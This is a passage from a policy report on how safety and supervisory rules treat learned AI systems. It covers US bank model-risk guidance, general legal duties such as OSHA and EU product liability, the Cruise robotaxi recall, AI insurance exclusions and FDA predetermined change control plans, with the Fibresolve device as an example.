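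Other changes to supervision may matter more than the footnote. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Those policies could limit how an examiner responds to a badly controlled AI agent, whether or not model guidance covers it.

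### Why the agencies left AI out

The Federal Reserve gave a fuller reason in a speech on 1 May 2026. It said that supervisors had gradually begun applying the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new and fast-changing technology might need a different approach. The revised guidance would therefore cover only traditional models and "basic AI applications". The speech left open which parts of model risk management should apply to AI.

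The exclusion reflects a real problem. If examiners required a full account of a language model's conceptual soundness, most banks could not provide one, because the developer keeps the code and training data private. A bank might then give up a useful tool, or spend months producing documents that reveal little about how the tool behaves.

But the guidance already has ways of dealing with this. Its section on vendor products applies the principles even though a bank may never see a supplier's code, data or methods. The bank can monitor the product's performance and compare its output with real outcomes. It could test the income extractor this way with a few hundred payslips. The materiality scale would also have kept the burden low for minor uses, such as a tool that drafts internal emails. Generative AI's novelty is a good reason not to prescribe detailed tests for it, but a much weaker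 reason to exclude it altogether.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the agencies. It argues that no fixed framework could keep pace with the technology, and that validation before use is "nearly impossible" for a model whose behaviour changes after release, whose inputs change with the threats it faces, and whose uses depend on how inventive the staff are. It also warns that not using AI carries risk, because criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software, and a bank is no safer when its validation rules delay its own defensive tools.

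The warning about delay is fair, and the guidance partly addresses it by allowing urgent use before validation is complete, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The argument about changing behaviour does not fit the exclusion very well, because it applies better to the nightly fraud model, which stays in scope, than to a frozen language model, which is excluded.

### Whether silence amounts to permission

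American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the agencies have left banks to work out the difficult part alone, particularly for agentic AI, and adds that insurance may not cover the resulting losses. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies leave large gaps in cover. The growth rate is weak evidence, because there was little generative AI to sue over in 2021. The gaps in cover are a better argument, since a bank could have neither agreed controls nor insurance.

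The exclusion will also matter more as banks give these systems more important work. According to an OCC report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions". The problems the report listed included a lack of explainability, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and difficulties with validation, all of which model risk guidance normally covers.

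*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

The usual reply is that leaving AI out of the guidance does not give banks permission to use it however they like. The opinion article in American Banker points out that other rules on what banks do with AI output have not changed, and that auditors already trace data from generative tools through credit models to the reserves banks hold against expected losses. Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use without new rules.

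Events since April mostly support this reply. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion mark. In October, six people familiar with the matter said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

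A bank that assumed from the footnote that nobody would ask about its chatbot was wrong within two months. The critics still have a point, because banks facing these questions have no agreed federal description of a good answer.

### The promised request for information

On the day they issued the guidance, the agencies announced that they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information is a formal invitation for banks and others to comment, and it often comes before new guidance.

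Some commentators saw this as the most important part of the announcement. Goodwin took it as a sign that formal guidance on AI was coming. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) called the exclusion "an RFI window", meaning a chance for the industry to influence what comes next.

On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. As of early December 2026, more than seven months after promising it, the agencies do not appear to have published it. Once they do, they will still have to collect comments, draft a text and agree on it, so joint guidance on generative AI is unlikely before well into 2027.

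### Guidance that includes AI in Canada, the UK and Singapore

CRA describes national approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. Canada, the UK and Singapore have all chosen to include AI.

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods and covers any kind of output, not only quantitative estimates. The income extractor would be a model under this definition, whichever type of AI the bank used to build it. A model's level of autonomy is one factor that can affect its risk rating.

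In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models for calculating capital. Its definition of a model is close to the 2011 US wording and still includes mathematical theories, but it also allows qualitative output, such as text. The PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if these are not models. This would cover the agent that the US guidance leaves out if the invoice payment rules were complex enough.

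The Monetary Authority of Singapore instead proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would assess each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

None of the three exempts a model because it recalibrates itself. The nightly fraud model would need a risk assessment, testing and monitoring in each country, much as it does under the US guidance. All three set out principles rather than technical rules, so none sets a numerical limit on how far small updates may change a model before someone has to validate it again. A bank in Toronto, like one in New York, would have to choose its own limit for the fraud model, but it would have much clearer instructions for the language model.

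## General legal duties that still apply to excluded systems

A bank whose chatbot falls outside model guidance must still operate safely, and a factory owner whose camera falls outside a machinery standard must still protect the staff. The term "residual general duties" here means broad duties like these, which apply whether or not a specific standard does. People who defend exclusions rely heavily on these duties. They argue that if the general duty is strong enough, leaving learned systems out of a standard changes who must work out what is safe but leaves nobody unprotected.

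Five questions help to compare the general legal duties with a safety standard: whether someone must hold evidence of safety before the system goes into use, who judges that evidence, what measure they judge it against, whether a regulator sees it, and what happens if the system fails. IEC 61508 settles the first three for an ordinary safety controller. The developer compiles the evidence before use, and an assessor judges it against the required SIL. The general duties cover the five questions much less consistently.

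### The US workplace duty

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires US employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses this general duty clause when none of its specific standards covers a hazard. OSHA has detailed rules on guarding presses but none specifically for robots. In the factory with the press camera, the clause would therefore matter most for the trolleys that the agentic version sends around the floor.

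If an employer contests a citation under the clause, OSHA must prove four things:

1. A hazard existed, and employees were exposed to it.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. There was a feasible way to remove the hazard or reduce it substantially.

The test comes largely from a 1973 appeals court decision, *National Realty*, about a foreman who died while riding on the running board of a loader. The company had a policy against this. The court threw out the citation because the government had not shown what else the company could feasibly have done.

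OSHA can cite an employer under the General Duty Clause even when no standard covers the hazard. In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed a trainer during a show. No OSHA standard covered work with whales, but in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the general duty citation, which carried a $7,000 fine. SeaWorld's own incident reports and precautions showed that it recognised the danger, and it could have used barriers or kept trainers at a distance. Like a learned system, a whale does not follow a written specification, and its past good behaviour does not guarantee good behaviour in the future. In July 2025 OSHA proposed to stop applying the clause to risks inherent in some performing and sporting work, an idea taken from the dissenting judge in the SeaWorld case.

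The clause does not require an employer to compile evidence before switching on a new system. OSHA usually learns of a problem through an inspection, a complaint or an injury report. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, both small compared with the cost of automating a warehouse.

### The British duty to reduce risk

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers, and other people their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". A separate section puts a similar duty on companies that make equipment for use at work. A 1949 court decision established that the phrase requires an employer to take a precaution unless the burden of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.

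Suppose the press camera has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of missing someone who is then killed, and the factory plans to use it for ten years. If preventing a death is worth about £2 million, the expected harm over that time is £2,000. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main enforcing authority, has suggested that costs of up to three times the benefit may still be proportionate for risks to workers. On that basis, the owner should be willing to spend £6,000 on a second, conventional sensor. If the real chance of a death is 1 in 1,000 a year, the figure rises to £60,000.

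The owner of a learned camera may not know which of those figures is right. Under British law this uncertainty counts against the owner, because a prosecuted employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In the US, OSHA would instead have to prove that a remedy was feasible.

British employers must also assess risks, and those with at least five employees must write down the main findings. Some evidence should therefore exist before the camera goes into use. But outside a few high-hazard industries, the HSE does not normally see the assessment until it inspects the site or investigates an accident. It can then order changes, stop the work or prosecute, and the courts can impose unlimited fines.

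### Product safety and liability in the EU

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products to the extent that more specific EU safety law does not. Companies may sell only safe products, meaning those with no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with their use. The factors for assessing safety include a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", where its nature makes them relevant.

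A baby monitor might keep learning what a normal night looks like and alert the parents when a toddler starts climbing out of the cot. Specific EU rules cover its radio and electrics, but the danger that it learns to ignore climbing would probably fall under the general regulation. Before selling the monitor, the maker has to analyse its risks and prepare technical documentation, which it must keep up to date for ten years. National authorities can ask for this documentation, but the maker does not need their approval to sell the monitor. If the monitor causes a serious accident, the maker has to report it, and the authorities can order a recall.

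A missing standard puts the maker at a disadvantage here, as it does under the machinery regulation, because the maker loses the presumption of safety that a listed European standard would give. Authorities then consider other standards, the state of the art, codes of good practice and what consumers can reasonably expect. For a monitor that keeps learning, the first three may offer very little guidance.

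The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not need to show that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn" after release. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour.

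If the toddler climbs out and breaks an arm, the maker cannot escape liability by showing that the monitor worked on the day of sale when the defect comes from software, including updates, that remains under the maker's control. The family can ask the court to order disclosure of technical evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the family shows that this is likely.

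These rules fit an adaptive system much better than most safety standards do. But the directive does not require a safety file, and no regulator checks anything under it. The family can also claim only after the child is hurt. A bank that loses money through a faulty model cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover pure financial loss.

### Vehicle defects and the Cruise robotaxi

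In the US, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve designs before sale. But it can order a recall for any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, including a defect in performance, whether or not a standard covers the part. In 1975 a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect from a record of failures, without identifying the engineering fault behind them. NHTSA therefore does not have to explain why a neural network keeps failing to detect cyclists. It still needs a record of failures, which on public roads consists largely of crashes.

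On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras, but the system did not consistently classify or track her after the impact.

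No federal safety standard covered how an automated car should behave after a crash. Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, but Cruise did not have to show NHTSA beforehand that its car could tell whether a person was trapped underneath. NHTSA's general power to deal with defects still applied. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how they responded to collisions. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

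That estimate illustrates the limits of acting on crash records. Even at the worse end of the range, a fleet driving a million miles a month would go ten months between such crashes on average. A pre-release review that asked how the car would detect a person beneath it might have found the problem before anyone was hurt.

NHTSA also received incomplete information. Since 2021 the agency had required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the reports. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

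California took the cars off its roads through its permit system. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, about two weeks before the recall became public. It cited an unreasonable risk to the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. The federal duty produced a recall within about five weeks, which is quick, but the state could act faster because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

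### Unsafe or unsound banking

Bank supervisors have far more access than road or workplace regulators, because examiners routinely inspect banks. Even where specific guidance doesn't apply, supervisors can act against an "unsafe or unsound practice". Depending on the circumstances, they can order a bank to stop, impose penalties or end its deposit insurance. The 2026 model guidance leaves generative and agentic AI to the general duty to avoid such practices.

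Congress never defined the phrase. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, then head of a federal savings regulator, gave Congress in 1966. He described it as conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be abnormal risk, loss or damage.

The OCC and the FDIC have narrowed the meaning of "unsafe or unsound" practices. Their rule took effect on 2 November 2026 and provides the first binding regulatory definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), an imprudent practice is unsafe or unsound only if it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, is likely to do so, or is likely to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. "Likely" means more than speculative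 or merely possible, but the agencies declined to set a percentage.

The rule also limits matters requiring attention (MRAs), the formal criticisms that a bank must act on. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but set similar limits for its own staff. An April memo by Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, used different wording. The Federal Reserve issued its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) in September. Leaving aside harm that has already happened, the thresholds compare as follows.

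| Step | OCC and FDIC rule | Federal Reserve memo, April 2026 | Must the bank act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness below the MRA threshold | A shortcoming below the MRA threshold | No |
| MRA | Imprudent, and could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm; or a violation of banking law | Significant probability of significant financial harm | Yes |
| Enforcement for an unsafe practice | Imprudent, and likely to cause material financial harm | Abnormal probability of abnormal financial harm | Yes |

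Suppose the language model that misreads monthly salaries as weekly ones costs a bank with $10 billion in capital $40 million in loan losses, or 0.4% of its capital. At large or risky banks, the OCC and FDIC lower the threshold for material harm and may look at a single business line, but not at a narrow product that is immaterial to the bank as a whole. An examiner might therefore be able to offer only an observation, and could not turn it into an MRA just because the bank ignored it.

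Harm to customers can lead to an MRA only if it also threatens the bank's finances or breaks the law. A model that unlawfully discriminates between borrowers could therefore lead to one. But the two agencies will not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because they lack the statutory authority.

In the April memo, Guynn and Williams told examiners to close an MRA promptly once the bank had fixed the problem, without testing whether the fix would last. If it failed, they could issue a new MRA. That is reasonable for a missing signature on a loan file but awkward for adaptive systems, because a fraud model that retrains every night could pass its tests in March and relearn the same mistake by June.

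### The dispute over limits on examiners

The OCC and FDIC argue in the Federal Register that examiners and bank boards have limited time and should spend it on risks that could cause a bank to fail. They cite the bank failures of March 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank's, as evidence that supervisors need to focus on material financial risk. They also want a clear national standard and more freedom for boards to make ordinary business decisions. The OCC expects to issue fewer matters requiring attention (MRAs), and estimates that this would likely save banks more than $100 million a year, partly because they would hire fewer consultants. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported in March that the OCC had already begun reviewing its outstanding MRAs against similar criteria.

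Some commenters on the proposed rule said that intervening only once material harm is likely would often be too late. Others warned that this threshold would prevent action on unlikely but very damaging events, or that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that the claim about weak procedures did not match their experience. The OCC conceded that the narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but considered this unlikely.

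Democratic senators had objected in February in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They argued that Congress had attached explicit tests of likelihood and materiality to other powers in the same section of the law, so the agencies should not add them where Congress had not. They called the proposal a "wait until something breaks" approach. In October, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, called for an end to the limits and warned that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, Law360 reported.

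The rule is stronger on technology than that criticism might suggest. The agencies explain that unsupported operating systems and poor patching could count as unsafe if the potential harm is severe and likely enough. Examiners can also issue an MRA even if the harmful outcome is not the most probable one. In 2022, for example, they could have treated a sharp rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable and criticised a bank that was vulnerable to it.

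The critics have a stronger case with agentic systems. An AI agent that makes payments might have a 1% chance each year of causing a ruinous loss. Few people would call that "likely", and an examiner would have little history to show that it was reasonably foreseeable. The examiner could still ask about the risk, but might not be able to require the bank to act on it.

### How an exclusion can weaken the duty

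Standards are evidence of what an industry knows about a hazard and can do about it, so an exclusion may make it harder for a regulator to prove that the hazard was recognised or that a remedy was feasible.

OSHA's general duty clause can be hard to enforce where no specific standard applies. In 2012 a 60-year-old temporary worker collapsed from heat stroke on his first day with an Ohio roofing company and later died. OSHA had no heat standard, so it cited the company under the general duty clause. In 2019 the commission that reviews OSHA citations threw out the case by two votes to one. It found that OSHA had proved neither that a heat hazard existed on the site nor that the company had failed to use a feasible remedy. Proving what a warehouse should have done about a learning robot would probably be harder, because the dangers of heat are well studied.

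Bank supervisors have a similar difficulty, because an unsafe practice must be contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation". Commenters asked the OCC and FDIC what this meant for emerging risks and novel activities. The agencies declined to publish a list and left it to examiners' judgment, based on objective facts and sound reasoning. An examiner who criticises how a bank tested a credit score can cite the model guidance, but if the criticism is about testing a language model, the bank can reply that no generally accepted standard exists yet.

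An exclusion can also help the regulator. ISO/TR 22100-5 leaves out machine learning that acts beyond set limits because its effects can be unpredictable. OSHA could cite that as proof that the machinery industry recognised the hazard. It would be harder for OSHA to prove that a feasible remedy existed. A company could argue that none did because its system belongs in Class III of ISO/IEC TR 5469. OSHA's best answer would be that the company could have installed a light curtain instead.

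The effect of exclusion on these duties depends largely on who has the burden of proof. In Britain, employers must show that nothing more was reasonably practicable, so the lack of an accepted method counts against them. Under the EU liability directive, technical complexity can help the injured person obtain a presumption. The directive also gives makers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence. The argument that exclusion weakens the duty is therefore strong for OSHA and US bank supervisors, and much weaker in Britain.

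### False assurance and the speed of broad duties

Some defenders of exclusion argue that a premature standard is worse than none, because a company could follow it, obtain a certificate and stop looking for problems. The American Banker opinion article criticising the US model guidance supports part of this argument. It says the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit large language models, and warns that AI committees and lists of approved tools can create the appearance of control.

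The worry about false assurance is a good reason to avoid detailed test requirements that nobody knows how to meet, but a weaker reason to say nothing. A standard could require a company to record what it does not know about a system, and nobody would mistake that record for proof of safety. Exclusions can also mislead, because a buyer who sees that a machine conforms to a safety standard may not realise that the scope clause excluded the learned part.

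The claim that broad duties adapt faster has better support. The wording on AI in IEC 61508 has not changed since the 1990s, whereas NHTSA's defect power applied to Cruise's software without amendment. In June, bank examiners began asking whether banks could shut an AI system down and whether it could reach data beyond its authorised limits, according to PYMNTS. Anand and colleagues reported that by October regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

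However, the June questions were meant only to deepen regulators' understanding, according to the same PYMNTS article. They did not impose requirements. A broad duty lets a regulator start work on a new technology immediately, but it does not specify what evidence a company should collect before the regulator gets involved.

### Whether liability and insurance fill the gap

In theory, a company that may have to pay compensation has reason to make a system safe even if no standard applies. Insurers strengthen that incentive by inspecting systems, charging more for risky ones or refusing to cover them. They played this role in the nineteenth century with steam boilers, for example.

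Some insurers are moving to exclude AI from liability cover. Since 1 January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from commercial general liability policies, according to American Banker. The wording comes from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is unrelated to the standards body with the same initials. These exclusions are optional, so their effect depends on how many insurers adopt them. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

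Verisk's exclusion is aimed at systems that create content or responses, so it probably would not affect a camera with a frozen model that only detects people. W. R. Berkley's exclusion is broader and would apply to almost any learned system in the policies that include it.

A bank whose policy excludes its language model may not recover much from the supplier either. The American Banker article notes that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, if the bank pays $500,000 a year for the income extractor and loses $40 million, it could recover at most 1.25% of the loss.

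Some insurers still cover AI systems. Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018, and in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from underperforming AI tools. Such policies could eventually serve some of the purposes of a standard, because an insurer has to test a model before it can set a price, but for now they are a specialist product. A company without cover is still liable, but an injured person can collect only what the company can pay.

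### The duties compared

Only the British duty and the EU product safety regulation clearly require a written safety assessment before use, and regulators do not normally review the assessment first under either one. Bank examiners have the best access to the systems, but their power to require changes now depends largely on the threat to the bank's finances.

| Duty | Must evidence exist before use? | Who judges it? | Against what measure? | Does the regulator see it? | What happens on failure? |
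|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace general duty | No | OSHA, then a review commission and the courts | A recognised serious hazard with a feasible remedy | Usually after a complaint, inspection or injury | Citation, fine and an order to fix the hazard |
| UK health and safety duty | Yes, a risk assessment | The employer, then the HSE and the courts | Whether the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate | Usually on inspection or after an accident | Order to change or stop work; prosecution and an unlimited fine |
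| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Yes, a risk analysis and technical file | The maker, then national authorities | No more than the minimum risk compatible with use | On request; the maker must report serious accidents | Withdrawal, recall and national penalties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | A civil court | The safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires | No regulator is involved | Compensation |
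| US vehicle defect law | Not for features that no federal standard covers | The maker, then NHTSA and the courts | Unreasonable risk to safety | Through crash reports and investigations | Recall and civil penalties |
| US ban on unsafe or unsound banking | Not specifically for excluded AI | Examiners, then the agencies and the courts | Prudent operation and likely material financial harm | Yes, during examinations | Observation, MRA or enforcement action |

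## Change plans approved in advance

Under most of the general duties, a regulator finds out about a change to a learned system after the maker has released it, and often after someone has been hurt. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker of a medical device describes in advance the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. The regulator reviews the plan together with the device, so its approval covers the way new versions are produced as well as the current version. If a later update follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

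### The legal basis in the United States

The FDA proposed such plans in its 2019 discussion paper and accepted some before any statute mentioned them (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices, which lets a maker change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA can require the maker to update the device's labelling, to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and to meet set performance levels.

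Section 515C also requires a company seeking 510(k) clearance by comparison with a device that has a PCCP to use the version the FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan. Otherwise, the company could rely on an update that no FDA reviewer had examined.

The FDA issued its final guidance on PCCPs for AI in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and describes the same three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A maker does not have to use its plan, but if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction.

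### The three parts of a plan

The discussion of medical rules described a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Suppose its maker gives up on having it learn after every diagnosis and instead wants to retrain it twice a year on scans from more hospitals.

| Part | What the maker writes | For the stroke program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen and whether a person or the software carries it out | Retraining every six months on new scans of the same type, to raise sensitivity |
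| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | A fresh set of test scans, a minimum sensitivity, and a notice to hospitals |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together | More strokes found, but possibly more false alarms or worse results on older scanners |

Most of the work in preparing a plan goes into the modification protocol. The maker must keep test data away from the developers, and the FDA says these data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The maker should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. It should also state that if an update fails its test and it cannot resolve the failure, it will record the failure and not release the update.

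A maker may repeat a test if an analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for example because someone loaded the wrong files. This is sensible if the analysis is honest, but a maker who keeps finding reasons to repeat a failed test will eventually pass it by luck.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA names three kinds of change that may suit a plan: improving measured performance, accepting new sources of input, and adapting the device for a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The agency recommends that a plan list only a few specific changes that the maker can test, and its guidance gives hypothetical examples.

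| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that cuts false alarms without losing much sensitivity | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion analyser for doctors | Running on smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
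| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Raising sensitivity and adding X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

A change can fall outside the plan even if it is an improvement. In the intensive care example, retraining unexpectedly lets the model predict instability, with no loss of sensitivity. But the maker never wrote down how it would test such predictions, so it cannot advertise the new ability without going back to the FDA. In the ventilator example, the maker planned the change but had to judge the results by a different standard from the one in the protocol, and that alone is likely to require a new submission.

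### Automatic updates and updates that differ between sites

PCCPs can in principle cover adaptive systems. The December 2024 text includes both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The planned frequency of changes can range from once a year or less, for a mainly locked device, to continuous adaptation during use.

The FDA is cautious about plans for automatic updates. It says it "will consider" them, notes that they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update may go. It also recommends that manufacturers discuss such a plan with the agency before submitting anything. None of its worked examples describes a model that retrains itself in use.

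A plan may also let devices at different sites change in different ways. The manufacturer must then explain which local conditions justify a local change, and the labelling should describe the version each user has. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model and installs it only at the relevant sites.

### Fibresolve, a plan in use

Fibresolve, a program made by the California company Imvaria, reads lung CT scans and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from similar conditions. The FDA first authorised it in 2024 as an aid to specialists, who combine its output with other evidence.

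The original evidence was modest. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the company tested the program on 300 past cases, 83 of them IPF. The program detected 41% of the IPF cases, compared with 13% for a panel of experts, but raised more false alarms. The agency objected that the study's definition of success favoured the device, and found only "a small probable benefit". Because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, the agency also required a study on modern images after release.

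Imvaria applied to add a PCCP in June 2025, and the FDA cleared it on 7 November, 130 days later. The public summary, published by the FDA (2025), lists three permitted changes:

- a new model architecture;
- new training data;
- extra inputs that are not images, such as age, sex and lung function results.

For each change, the company must show that the new version is equivalent to the prior one and apply the same statistical standards as in the original clearance. The main risk listed for each change is that the program may perform worse or work less well on new groups of patients. The summary says updates must be at least "non-inferior" but not how much worse a version may be and still qualify.

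A later paper on the program's second version, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), reports that the plan set that margin at 10 percentage points. The new version adds a second neural network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity along with the scan. If any of these is missing, the program uses the old model.

| Result on the same 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
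|---|---|---|
| IPF cases detected, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher than version 1's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. Version 2 passed easily because even the bottom of that range is well inside the margin, but the data do not show that it is better. On the 137 scans thin enough to meet the product's labelling, version 2 found 23 of 40 IPF cases and version 1 found 22.

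A 10-point margin is generous for a program that detects 41% of cases, because a version that detected 31% would miss about a quarter of the patients the original had found. The plan also requires each version to meet the fixed thresholds set for the original device. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include Imvaria's chief executive, tested version 2 against minimums of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

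The test also reused the 300 patients from the original study. This allows a fair comparison between versions, but it cannot show how either one performs on today's scanners, which was the FDA's original worry. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not a new independent validation. If the company tests versions 3, 4 and 5 on the same patients, its developers may favour designs that happen to suit those 300 people. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

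The paper describes the plan as part of the device's original authorisation, but the FDA's summary shows that the company added it in 2025. The FDA had therefore already reviewed a finished product, with known weaknesses, when it considered how that product might change. Both versions of Fibresolve are frozen models. So far, the company has used its plan to replace one with the other, not to let either learn in service.

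### How many devices have a plan

In the best available count, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had a PCCP. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. US companies made 17 of them.

The figure is probably out of date, because the FDA issued its final guidance only in December of that year. The FDA now records in its public database whether a clearance includes an authorised plan, so a newer count would be fairly easy to make. Finding out how many makers have used their plans would be harder, because an update that follows a plan needs no new submission. The Fibresolve paper is useful partly because it reports such an update in detail.

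The same study found that only 77 of the 168 public summaries reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients tested, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. This gap is a weakness for any device, but it matters more for one that will change. The FDA expects the device to remain safe across the whole intended population after each update, and an outside researcher cannot check that without knowing who was in the original test.

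### The international guidance and the EU AI Act

On 6 August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It adopts the three American parts almost unchanged, but calls the modification protocol a "change plan". The document applies to medical device software whether or not the software uses AI.

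Under the IMDRF's principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and maintained throughout the product's life. The forum wants acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. It also wants makers to monitor the cumulative effect of their updates, which matters if each update is slightly worse than the last.

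The IMDRF acknowledges that a plan makes the first application longer and harder to review, and that some regulators have the same fixed time limit for review whether or not an application includes a plan. It suggests that makers who fear a delayed launch submit the plan later, with their first application for a change. Imvaria did much the same when it added a plan to a device already on sale. The IMDRF also warns that some countries do not accept these plans, and that some may not allow local changes for a single hospital or patient.

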